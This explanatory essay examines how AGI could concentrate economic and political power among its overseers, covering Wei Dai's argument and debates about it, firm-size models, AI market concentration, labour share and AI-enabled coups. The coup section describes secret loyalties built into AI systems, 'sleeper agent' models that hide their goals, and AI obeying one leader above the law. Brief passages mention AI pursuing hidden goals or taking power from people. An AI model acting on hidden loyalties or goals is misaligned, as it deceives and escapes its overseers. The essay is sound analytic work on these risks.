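# How the Economics of AGI Could Concentrate Power Among the People Who Control It

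## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do. The danger described here arises even when people can control AGI, whereas much of the writing on AGI's dangers is about systems that escape human control. An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what the person or group controlling it wants. Those people are its overseers, such as the leaders of a company or a head of government. If AGI can replace the employees and officials overseers now depend on, the overseers will need nobody else, and a very small number of people could come to run most of the economy and, through it, the state.

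In a takeover by misaligned AI, the system pursues goals nobody meant to give it, and everyone loses power, including its developers. If the AI is obedient, its few overseers could instead use it to gain power at everyone else's expense. Better alignment makes a misaligned takeover less likely, but it doesn't by itself stop overseers from accumulating power. It could even help them, because an AI that reliably follows orders is more useful to whoever gives the orders.

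Power is unequal today, but nobody holds close to all of it. *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the problem by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. A forum post with the same main title traces the threat of extreme concentration to AI "progressively replacing the need for humans", which could leave states unaccountable to their citizens.

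The economic form of this worry has a traceable origin. In March 2019 Wei Dai, who had worked in cryptography before writing about AI risk, published *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* on LessWrong, an online forum. Dai wanted a list complete enough that, if none of its items came about, the world would mostly have escaped existential risk from AI. On 13 June Dai added four entries. Commenters had suggested three of them. The fourth was Dai's own: "Economics of AGI causing concentration of power amongst human overseers". (Daniel Kokotajlo, who offered to maintain the list, became its coauthor in January 2020.)

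Other entries on the list are related. Two concern humans and human-aligned AIs losing property or influence because they cannot compete, which is closer to the misaligned case. Another, suggested by William Saunders, concerns an ideological or religious group that controls AI and imposes its values on everyone else. Dai's entry gives an economic reason why a few people might end up in control, whatever they believe.

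### The argument of June 2019

The entry is one line long and links to a short post from six days earlier, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019). Dai starts with economies of scale, the fall in cost per unit that many industries see as an organisation grows, and names some of the causes.

Fixed costs give companies with more customers an advantage. A program that costs $100 million to write and $1 to deliver costs $101 per customer with a million customers, but $2 with a hundred million. Network effects also favor larger companies, because some products become more valuable as more people use them. Ten telephones allow 45 different pairs of people to talk, and a hundred allow 4,950.

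Merging monopolies is the least familiar cause. Suppose a mine is the only seller of a metal that costs it $20 a unit to produce, and a single manufacturer turns each unit into one engine at no further cost. At a price of p dollars, customers buy 100 − p engines. If the two companies are separate, each adds its own markup. The mine maximizes its profit by charging the manufacturer $60, the manufacturer then charges customers $80, and 20 engines are sold for a combined profit of $1,200. If the two merge, the mining division can supply the metal at marginal cost, the $20 it costs to produce one more unit. The merged firm then maximizes its profit by charging $60 an engine, selling 40 engines and making $1,600, so the owners and the customers both gain. The merger reduces deadweight loss, the value of trades that would benefit both sides but do not happen because the price is too high. Some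 of that loss remains because the merged firm still charges its outside customers a monopoly price.

Dai argues that coordination costs have kept one company from absorbing all the others, despite the advantages of size. An organisation bears these costs because its members have different aims or information, and Dai holds that they grow faster than headcount. For example, a company that grows from 10 people to 100 has ten times the staff but 110 times as many pairs of people who might misunderstand or work against each other. At some size the added coordination costs outweigh the savings from being larger, and the firm stops growing.

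A simple formula, not Dai's own, shows the logic. If a firm has fixed costs F and n equally productive workers, and each worker costs the firm k dollars of friction per colleague, then the cost per worker is roughly F/n + kn, which is lowest when n = √(F/k). With F at $100 million and k at $1, the best size is 10,000 workers. If k falls to one cent, the best size rises to 100,000. Removing 99% of the friction therefore makes the best size ten times larger, but only removing all of it eliminates the limit, so much depends on how complete the removal would be.

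Dai thinks it would be nearly complete. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* the imagined company has only AGI workers, all intent-aligned to the chief executive. Every cost that comes from people wanting different things then goes away, and the list of those costs is long:

- The principal-agent problem is the loss that arises when someone hired to act for another pursues their own aims, like a salesperson who gives away discounts to hit a bonus target. Monitoring and auditing exist largely to contain it.
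- Asymmetric information causes trouble when one side knows something and has reason to hide it. In a "market for lemons", buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, so they offer low prices and the owners of good cars stay away.
- Costly signalling is effort spent on proving something rather than producing anything, such as a qualification taken only to impress an employer.
- A bad Nash equilibrium is a situation that everyone dislikes and nobody can improve by acting alone. Each department pads its budget request because the others do.

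Copies of one AGI would have the same values, or at least much closer values than different humans have, so they could ask each other for the information they needed and get honest answers. Dai had previously written about AIs cutting coordination costs by merging their utility functions (numerical statements of what an agent wants). The June argument doesn't depend on utility functions, and it works for any AGI that follows one person's instructions.

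If only output matters, Dai sees no reason why copies of a single AGI should not run the whole economy. Some governments may notice this and, as soon as it becomes feasible, nationalise all productive resources and put them under one AGI, perhaps aligned to "a supreme leader or to a small, highly coordinated group of humans". These countries would outcompete those unwilling to follow, unless the holdouts had some other advantage. Dai had in mind a world where AI improves gradually enough for states to react to one another.

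All of this is reasoning from textbook economics. Dai doesn't estimate how much of a real firm's cost comes from conflicting aims. For the claim that friction grows faster than headcount, Dai cites discussions of *Moral Mazes*, a book about corporate managers. Economists have since built formal models of centralised ownership under AGI. Readers first tested the 2019 post's argument in its comment section.

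### The exchange with Rohin Shah

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, shared a draft summary of the post for a newsletter. Shah found the argument "quite compelling" for human-level AGI that can be intent-aligned, but raised several doubts.

The first was that agreeing on goals does not spread knowledge. In Shah's experience of large companies, the difficulty was usually that the company's plan was so big and complicated that it was hard to understand, and rarely a clash of aims with the employer. Perfectly loyal workers would still have to pass all that information around. Dai replied that they could use what the economist Robin Hanson calls the "divisions" model: each division runs like a separate company, and a chief executive steps in only where coordination is worthwhile, for instance by setting efficient internal prices. Shah worried that divisions that survive or fail together lose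 the information that comes from watching independent firms succeed and fail. Dai pointed out that each division can keep its own accounts and be closed if it loses more than it is worth to the rest. Shah called this a good point, but wondered whether each division might become a monopoly with nothing to compare it against.

By the end, Shah was "more convinced" that principal-agent problems outweigh the other frictions. Dai conceded that Hanson had claimed people with perfectly matched values can still coordinate quite badly. Hanson had not answered when Dai asked what else causes poor coordination. Nobody in the thread had measurements, so they were guessing at what remains of k in the formula above.

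They also discussed Comprehensive AI Services, a design that the technologist Eric Drexler had proposed, in which many specialised systems each do one kind of task. Shah said Dai's argument would not hold there, since the services would probably have principal-agent problems with one another. Dai agreed, and saw this as a reason to expect competition to push the world from such services towards unified AGI. Shah thought that was reasonable, but said the main argument for Drexler's design is that it looks easier to build.

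The larger disagreement was over institutions. Shah did not expect companies to gain this kind of power, because laws already restrain them and Shah saw no strong reason to think those laws would lapse. A more powerful government seemed acceptable to Shah as long as voters controlled it, but it would be dangerous if it escaped their control, perhaps by using AI propaganda good enough to win every election.

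Dai doubted that the restraints would last. Countries limit the size of firms partly because bloated monopolies make economies less efficient, and inefficient economies fall behind. If AGI makes giant firms efficient, countries that drop the limits would gain an advantage over their rivals. Dropping them could look reasonable at the time, since blocking a merger like that of the mine and the engine maker would keep prices higher. Dai also suggested that existing law might not stop monopolies in different industries from merging, because the merger need not lessen competition in either industry. Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would apply, and wanted to ask a lawyer or social scientist.

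On reflection, Dai conceded that antitrust law also exists because voters fear concentrated power, and that this pressure would continue wherever it has force. Shah thought this fear was the main explanation for antitrust law, and would have been "surprised but not shocked" to learn that competition between countries explained most of it. Shah also noted that one AGI could control a whole economy only if the government agreed. Dai's original scenario already involved nationalisation, so their views were closer than they first appeared.

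The remaining question was whether countries would be forced to follow a rival that centralised. Dai pointed to the years when the Soviet economy looked as though it might overtake the West, and many Westerners came to favour central planning. Dai admitted that this example is also a warning against predicting the future from theory. Shah accepted that direct military competition would create such pressure, but asked what else countries compete on. A country with a sluggish economy does not disappear the way a wasteful firm does when it goes bankrupt. At most, its voters change the government. Shah saw little reason to expect the most efficient arrangement to win unless something removed the losers.

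Dai first answered that less efficient countries would lose bargaining power over the long-term future, including the settlement of space. Shah replied that this matters only if governments think that far ahead and trust the argument enough to act on it. Dai then granted that the model had been too simple and offered a more down-to-earth one. In it, authoritarian states would centralise for political reasons, and states with weak laws would let markets centralise them. Leaders and voters would also want diplomatic and military standing, and wars might break out. The only opposing force Dai could see was political resistance in some countries, and if those countries fell far behind, they would have little say in what came next.

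This last version is more plausible than the original, though less tidy. It no longer requires every country to be forced to copy the most efficient one, and depends instead on the size of the growth gap between centralised and dispersed economies. Neither writer had an estimate of that gap.

### Would coordination matter that much?

A year later Dai invited Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, to criticise the post. Ngo replied in the comments under *AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020), expecting AGIs to differ so much in intelligence that savings on coordination would hardly matter by comparison. Differences between human minds already have huge effects, and differences between AGIs would presumably be larger.

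If that is right, it weakens Dai's mechanism more than Dai's conclusion. A country with a far more capable AGI could pull ahead of one that had only merged all its firms. But the overseers of the most capable AGI would then have the advantage, so power could still concentrate around them, for a different reason. Power would stay dispersed only if many parties had systems of similar quality, and then coordination costs would matter again.

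Ngo had other objections. If a country handed all its resources to one AGI, people would ask how anyone knows it is aligned, and those worried about near-term safety would join those worried about long-term safety in opposing the idea. If every copy obeys the same person, the plan makes that person a dictator, and Ngo noted that people are usually hard to persuade to accept that. Aligned AGI would also create such abundance that economic competition might matter less, leaving only military rivalry to push countries toward the plan. Dai's case assumes alignment, so the first objection falls outside it, but a real government could not make that assumption. The dictatorship objection seems the most serious one for a democracy, though it has less force in a country that already has a dictator.

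Ngo also wrote in the main text that many AGIs working together would need norms for sharing information and might end up with conflicting goals, which bears on the assumption that copies behave as one. Ngo judged the scenario possible but "very far from a coherent picture", and compared it to a prediction made a thousand years ago that instant communication would force every country to nationalise its resources. Dai did not respond to these points in the thread.

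### Earlier versions, and Dai's later view

The idea that AI could escape the inefficiencies of human organisations predates 2019. A commenter under Dai's post quoted a passage from *Superintelligence* in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that bureaucracy and conflicting interests limit human-run projects, while the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own. Such a system would have no unhappy staff for rivals to poach or bribe. Bostrom was explaining how a leading AI project might keep its secrets and extend its lead, and how an AI could pursue hidden goals of its own. Dai applied much the same observation to AI that obeys a person.

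Dai also recalled Carl Shulman's paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, which discusses groups of digital copies of human brains so united in their values that individuals will sacrifice themselves for the group. Shulman argued that one country could try to regulate such groups, but that if economies doubled in size within weeks, a country that allowed them might quickly become dominant economically and militarily. Other countries might then drop their own rules, and a country with a large enough lead could disarm the rest. Dai expected AGI to take this further, because copies of one AGI could each learn a different speciality and probably stay loyal to the whole. With brain copies, assigning each job to the copy that does it best means mixing copies of different people, whose values differ, though Dai allowed that clever ways of organising them might work nearly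 as well.

Dai has held to this conclusion since. In a comment from 2024 or earlier, Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarianism, wrote that AGI makes totalitarianism more likely and that this was part of the reason for supporting a pause in AI development. In *Wei Dai's Shortform* in October 2025, Dai listed concentration of power among several "non-takeover AI risks" and wrote that post-AGI economics may structurally favour it and "defy any good solutions". Dai thought it likely that reducing at least one of the listed risks to an acceptable level would require a long pause, perhaps of several decades. One reader doubted that even a pause that long would be enough, since people have been working on the principal-agent problem for centuries.

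## Would AGI make a few owners richer and more efficient than many?

Dai argued in 2019 that firms using AGI could grow far larger because their staff would no longer have conflicting aims. People often confuse this with two other claims, that one company will end up selling everyone their AI and that income will move from workers to owners. Each can be true without the others. A café chain could buy out every rival while a dozen competing suppliers sold it AI, and shareholders as a group could collect most of a country's income even if none of its firms were especially large.

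### Do firms that use AI grow larger?

Shah's first doubt about Dai's argument was that perfectly loyal workers would still have to pass knowledge around. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic version of this point in 1945, against colleagues who thought a planning board with enough information could direct an economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek answered that no board could ever have the information, because much of it is what particular people know about their own place at a given moment, such as which lorry is about to travel half empty or what spare stock could cover a gap in supplies. Much of it is also hard to put into words, so he concluded that decisions had to stay with the people on the spot.

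*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) asks how much of this would survive AGI. Its economic model has a headquarters and some local managers, who might run the cafés in a franchise. The parties first settle who owns the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could have joined. If talks with headquarters collapse, a manager can still earn something only by owning the café. This fallback gives a manager who owns the café a larger share of the proceeds, and so a reason to work harder.

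Three quantities decide which arrangement produces more:

- λ, the coordination multiplier, is how many times more an extra unit of effort yields when headquarters directs several sites together than when it works with one. If λ is 1.5, coordination adds 50%.
- α, the local autonomy share, is the fraction of that one-site yield that a manager could still get without headquarters.
- K is the number of sites whose information headquarters can process in time to act on it.

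If local knowledge cannot be transferred, local ownership is more efficient. A second café is useless to headquarters without what its manager knows, so owning the building does not increase headquarters' incentives, and it leaves the manager without a café to run if the two part ways.

AI can make the knowledge portable by digitising records, learning experts' habits from traces of their work, and finding unnoticed patterns. Headquarters can then own both the café and the knowledge. With two sites, central ownership is sure to beat local ownership if λ exceeds 1 + 3α. This condition comes from the Shapley weights. Of the six orders in which the parties can join, a manager comes second, just after headquarters, in one, and comes before headquarters in three. The part of the manager's incentive that depends on ownership is therefore λ/6 under central ownership and 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership.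 Multiplying both by six gives the threshold. If α is 0.2, central ownership is sure to win when coordination makes effort more than 1.6 times as productive.

With N similar sites, the threshold becomes (N/K)(1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)). For ten cafés with α still at 0.2, λ must exceed about 6.2 if headquarters can keep track of only two of them (K = 2), about 2.5 if it can keep track of five, and about 1.24 if it can keep track of all ten. AI that raises K can therefore make central ownership the better choice even if coordination becomes no more valuable.

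These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for central ownership to be better. If λ is 3 and K is 2, the ten cafés miss the threshold, but central ownership may still be better, for instance because headquarters' own effort is especially valuable. As the threshold falls, central ownership is certain to be better in more cases, but it may already have been better in some of them.

The formula also shows how much capacity one office would need to run a whole economy. When N is very large, the threshold is close to (N/K)(1 + α), so capacity has to grow as fast as the economy to keep the threshold from rising. With α at 0.2, a headquarters that could process half of all sites would need λ above 2.4 to be sure of winning, however fast its computers were. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate λ or α for any real industry, and they call their assumption that λ is the same for every combination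 of sites "quite strong".

The evidence comes mostly from American retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields began using a system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. The four largest US retailers' share of the market rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Across industries, firms that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow larger, more in sales than in headcount.

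These figures are consistent with the model but don't test it, because they are all correlations from before AGI. Bulk buying could explain part of the rise in retail concentration, and a market where four firms hold 40% is much less concentrated than one where a single firm holds everything.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that could keep decisions local. People may stay better at physical work, at reading faces and at rare cases on which a system has little data. Signals take time to travel. Laws can block mergers or require a human to sign off, and many people may want a human judge or therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to cover a shrinking part of the economy, though local decisions may do better during a turbulent transition.

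Some of these forces would keep decisions local without spreading ownership. A Mars rover has to act on its own because a signal from Earth takes minutes to reach it, yet one agency owns it. A firm could delegate just as freely to AGI branch managers who all obey the same chief executive. In the model, the advantage of local ownership is that it motivates a human manager, and an intent-aligned AGI would not need motivating.

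### Would one company sell the AI?

A giant firm's advantage over its rivals depends partly on whether they can buy AI as good as its own. They might have little choice of supplier if AI were a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward concentration. Training GPT-4, then the leading model, cost an estimated $100 million or more, while answering one more question cost very little, so two firms training similar models would spend the large sum twice. One model can also serve many industries with small changes, and the first companies can secure scarce chips, data and engineers. Because such models might do every kind of work, their makers could compete for the entire economy. Vipra and Korinek expected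 strong competition only among less capable models.

Fourteen months later, the same economists described a very different market in *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). Sixteen labs had models better than the original GPT-4, and xAI, which Elon Musk had founded in March 2023, had reached the top three within 17 months. Users comparing the two directly would prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time, and many observers thought that prices barely covered running costs. Korinek and Vipra still saw a danger of later concentration, because spending on computing for frontier models had been roughly tripling each year.

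Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, doubt that the danger is serious. They argue that the market has room for several companies, because one that spends $1 billion on training a model and perhaps $5 billion on running it can take in more than $10 billion. They also argue that rivals can cheaply match the best models about six months later. The cost of training a model of a given ability halves roughly every eight months, and ability rises so slowly with computing power that a slightly weaker model is much cheaper to make. In late 2024 the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported training a model far better than GPT-4 for just over $5 million. They write that railways would not have made especially harmful monopolies if the cost of laying track had fallen this fast in the nineteenth century.

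Falling training costs explain only part of the discount. If costs halve every eight months, they fall by only about 40% in six months. The rest of the discount has to come from settling for a somewhat weaker model, or from skipping research that the leader has already paid for. Goldstein and Salib accept that DeepSeek's figure leaves out research costs.

Their other main argument is about user data. Vipra and Korinek identified a modest network effect, in which more users produce more training data and so a better model. Goldstein and Salib reply that labs now improve models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to success, so good problems matter more than a large number of users. User data may become more important again, though. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects,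 identifies an area in which closed labs, which sell access to their models without publishing them, could pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to users' feedback.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, offer a test of the six-month claim. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long ago a closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Open models are also cheaper. Mozilla, which champions them, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the best one costs 60% as much as the closed leader and scores three points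 lower on a widely used index.

Other measures are less favourable to open models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a lag of six to seven months in hacking skills. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* gives a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the larger figure may be more accurate. Still, Goldstein and Salib's figure of six months is about right, and no company has a monopoly.

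The lag is also measured only from when a closed model goes on sale. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a lab used a model internally for four months before releasing it, a rival 93 days behind the public version would be about seven months behind the lab. Even a steady lag leaves the newest and most valuable tasks to the closed labs. Interconnects counts only four substantive closed labs.

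This competition depends heavily on Chinese labs, which need scarce chips. American export controls limit the chips these labs can buy, and Korinek and Vipra found in 2024 that China still relied on foreign suppliers despite huge state investment. If Chinese labs stopped releasing their models' weights, the gap on Raschka's measure would nearly double, from 93 days to Ergo's 177.

Goldstein and Salib analyse only the market for models, leaving out chips and cloud computing, which they agree look more concentrated. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips that train and run most large models. Google, AMD and others have since been trying to take some of that market.

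This omission is serious for AGI because the number of AGI workers an owner can employ depends on the chips available to run them. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to AI agents, their quality, and how many a user can run. It points out that once weights are public, computing power and engineering skill become the limits. Suppose two firms download the same free model, and one has enough chips to run a million copies while the other can run ten thousand. Competition between model makers would not narrow that hundredfold gap. Ownership of computing power therefore seems a more likely route to concentration than a monopoly in models.

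### Would income move from workers to owners?

Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which competition keeps AI cheap. Four AI companies take in $10 trillion each but keep only about 1% as profit, and the investors who paid for the technology earn poor returns. Most of the gains go to the rest of society, and wealth inequality may fall. They add that ordinary people would not be guaranteed a share of the gains, and that the companies would still be immensely powerful.

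Who receives the gains from AGI depends more on the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, than on which firm wins. When firms replace staff with AI, money that used to go on wages goes to the owners of whatever is still scarce, such as chips, land and power stations. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that ownership of capital and land is already much more unequal than income. If work paid little, people who owned nothing would find it very hard to catch up by working harder.

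In a hypothetical economy of 100 people, everyone earns the same wage, but ten large owners hold 80% of the capital and the other ninety people hold the rest.

| | At the start | Output triples, labour share falls to 10% | Output triples, labour share stays at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | $10 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Wage per person | $60,000 | $30,000 | $180,000 |
| Income of each large owner | $380,000 | $2,190,000 | $1,140,000 |
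| Income of each other person | about $69,000 | $90,000 | about $207,000 |
| Large owners' share of all income | 38% | 73% | 38% |

When the labour share falls, the other ninety people are about 30% richer than before, but the large owners' share of income almost doubles. This happens whether their capital is in one firm or a thousand. But the large owners are still ten people in a hundred. For a handful of people to end up with most of the economy, some owners' wealth would have to grow faster than the others'.

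Faster-than-exponential growth could make a few owners richer than many by widening their lead. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy twice the size of another on the same path stays twice its size. If the growth rate keeps rising along that path, the larger economy always grows faster because it is further along, so the ratio between them increases.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which an economy's size at time t is e raised to the power t², and the leader is one unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is then larger than the follower's by a factor of e raised to the power 2t + 1. This factor is about 2.7 at t = 0, 20 at t = 1 and 150 at t = 2. The gap widens even though the follower repeats everything the leader did, one unit of time later.

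A lag of four months in AI models might then matter a great deal. An economy four months ahead of an otherwise identical one is about 1% larger if output doubles every 20 years, twice as large if it doubles every four months, and sixteen times as large if it doubles every month. This arithmetic assumes that whole economies lag by as much as their models do, that followers cannot shorten the delay by copying, and that chip factories and power stations don't hold the leader back. No economy could keep accelerating forever, but MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the leader could use even a temporary advantage to secure minerals, energy sites and patents before others saw their importance, which could make catching up practically impossible.

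All of this matters less if wages hold up, and they might. Suppose a clinic spends half its budget on equipment and half on nurses. If AI makes the equipment almost free and the clinic still needs as many nurses, nearly all its spending will go to wages. The same would happen across the economy if AI mostly replaced machinery and software while people kept the tasks that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list, such as work that customers want a human to do.

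The evidence so far is mixed. According to Sharp and colleagues, economy-wide studies find the labour market fairly stable. In the industries most exposed to AI, hiring for junior roles has fallen while senior employment has held steady or grown. Some studies of individual firms find that AI helps less experienced workers most. But most of this research predates autonomous agents, and those firms gave AI to their staff as a tool, so the findings are little guide to the effects of an AI that can do the whole job.

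If AGI can do an hour of a person's cognitive work equally well for $2 of computing, a company has no economic reason to pay the person more than $2 for that hour. A chip shortage would raise this limit and protect wages for a time, but it would also enrich the chips' owners. Wages are therefore most likely to stay good for physical work that robots cannot yet do and for work that customers specifically want a person to do.

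Good wages also would not guarantee a high labour share. If output in the hypothetical economy rose tenfold while the labour share fell to 10%, each person's wage would rise from $60,000 to $100,000, but the ten large owners would receive 73% of all income.

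## How could economic control become political control?

Great wealth does not give anyone control of a state. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* treats power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist, and by that standard even the largest fortunes buy little. According to *Extreme power concentration*, the three richest men in the world are together worth around $1 trillion, but none of them can raise a tax, order an arrest or send an army abroad. To get those things done, they would have to win over people inside the state, who can refuse.

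Rulers also depend on other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how states have needed their citizens to run the economy and the administration, pay taxes, and serve as soldiers. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its secret police. This dependence has given ordinary people leverage. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and Kulveit and colleagues think such investment helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies after two generations.

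A ruler could use AGI to replace tax inspectors, clerks and soldiers. The AIs would all want whatever the ruler wants, like the chief executive's workers in Dai's 2019 argument. The change could come slowly, with elections and laws still in place, or suddenly, through a coup.

### When the state no longer lives on wages

The slow route starts with tax. Suppose the government of the hundred-person economy described earlier takes 30% of all income. At first it collects $3 million, including $1.8 million from wages. After output triples and the labour share falls to 10%, it collects $9 million, with only $0.9 million from wages. If every worker then stopped paying tax, the government would still have $8.1 million, nearly three times its original budget.

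A government that taxes data centres instead of wages resembles a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Kulveit and colleagues note that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that the government can use its oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Some writers call the AI version an "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals do worse by their ordinary citizens than countries with more varied economies. Spending on schools and hospitals raises revenue from taxes on wages, because educated and healthy people earn more. It does much less for revenue from taxes on data centres, so this spending could fall even if nobody wishes citizens harm.

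Political scientists disagree about how much oil has harmed democracy. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that researchers who make such comparisons can mistake the effects of a country's older weaknesses for effects of its oil. They followed countries over time, some from 1800, and found no general tendency for resource income to promote dictatorship. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over oil industries whose profits had mostly gone to foreign companies.

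If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the profits from AI. A government that taxed or owned the AI industry could stop depending on its citizens for revenue, whereas one that let companies keep the money would still need other taxpayers, or would come to depend on the companies. There is also stronger evidence that oil helps autocracies last than that it makes democracies collapse. Norway, for example, was a settled democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has stayed one. So the comparison with oil gives more cause for worry about countries that are already autocratic, and is weak evidence about established democracies.

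AI could also give a government more control than oil wealth does. Even the richest oil state has needed soldiers, who could disobey, but AI could eventually do the policing as well as pay for it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI to keep up with rival states, and because it should cost less than a human bureaucracy and would not take bribes or build a following of its own. Crime might fall and public services improve. But AI surveillance could also let a government stop protests before they put any pressure on it, and laws written and interpreted by AI might become too complicated for anyone to challenge without AI help.

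Economic control could become political control even if elections continued. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describes an America in which voters are getting richer and choose whichever candidate offers them the nicest benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people read and believe. Kulveit and colleagues also describe ordinary citizens losing influence, but they are less sure that any oligarchs would stay in charge. AI might work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise, so much of the power might pass to the AI systems themselves.

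Voters may keep control, as Shah suggested to Dai, and recent American politics partly supports this. Leading the Future, a political fund that aims to discourage AI regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the fund received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026 and faced an electorate that wanted regulation, while funds favouring AI safety had become a major force. Political spending evidently does not guarantee election wins, at least while voters still earn most of the wages and pay most of the taxes.

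*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. Angry voters might interrupt that progress, but they would have to act in time. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) points out that democracy is historically an exception and rests on unusual conditions that may not last. If one of those conditions is that the state needs its people, voters can write protections into law while it still does, but would have much less bargaining power afterwards.

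### What a coup would no longer need

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines a faster route, in which a small group or even one person seizes a state illegitimately, relying on AI in place of human supporters. It considers AI that is better than top human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run between one and ten billion copies of a system that used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Each copy could work about five times as many hours a year as a person, so together they would be equivalent to between 5 and 50 billion workers, compared with a human workforce of under four billion.

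People trying to seize power have always needed help from others who can refuse. Soldiers can disobey, civil servants can resign and workers can strike, so even dictators have to keep enough of them on their side. An AI workforce with a singular loyalty, meaning that it obeys one leader above the law or the institution, would remove this check. Forethought gives the example of a government that rushes to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority, so the robots would carry out an illegal order in some situations. Forethought doesn't expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, and predicts pressure for military systems to obey the law, but leaders who already have a lot of authority might push the other way.

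Plotters also risk discovery, and the risk grows with each person they recruit, who might talk or be exposed by vetting. A secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group, could let them avoid discovery. If a company's leader had already replaced the staff with obedient AI, that AI could build the secret loyalty into later systems without any other human knowing, and the army might end up using some of those systems. Researchers have shown that hidden dispositions are possible by building "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. But nobody has yet shown that such a disposition could survive several generations of models and then military testing.

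A group that plans to break the constitution has to outwit its opponents, even if it has obedient staff and a well-kept secret. Those opponents are normally of similar ability, because strategists, lawyers and security experts work for many different employers. If only a few executives or officials could use the most capable AI, they might out-plan everyone whose job was to restrain them. Auditors with weaker AI would also be less likely to find a secret loyalty. Forethought thinks this exclusive access could arise if development becomes too expensive for most companies, if a government centralises the work, or if AI speeds up its own improvement and the leading project pulls far ahead.

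A small armed force might be enough to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Afterwards, the new ruler could replace even the coup's human supporters with AI. That prospect might deter some people from joining, because a general who helped a leader replace generals with AI would have no leverage over that leader later.

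All of this requires AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought published the analysis in April 2025. Singular and secret loyalties would matter only once armies and governments had given AI real responsibilities.

### How likely is it?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) arrives this century and that AI systems are reliably intent-aligned. If there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, futures in which they do contribute about 12 percentage points to the overall probability. Futures in which either assumption fails need a separate estimate.

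Heads of government take part in scenarios that make up over half of that 23%. nonplus gives the most weight to two of these: an authoritarian state pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. nonplus puts this figure lower mainly because a company's government would probably notice the company's growing power and could step in.

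These numbers are almost entirely judgements. They combine direct gut estimates with the output of a simple model whose inputs are gut estimates about narrower questions. Splitting a question up can expose inconsistencies, but it can't make up for missing evidence. Such a model can also be sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Suppose a route needs five steps and each has a 75% chance. The whole route then has a 24% chance, but this falls to 12% at 65% a step and rises to 44% at 85%. Few people could say with confidence which of the three estimates for each step is right.

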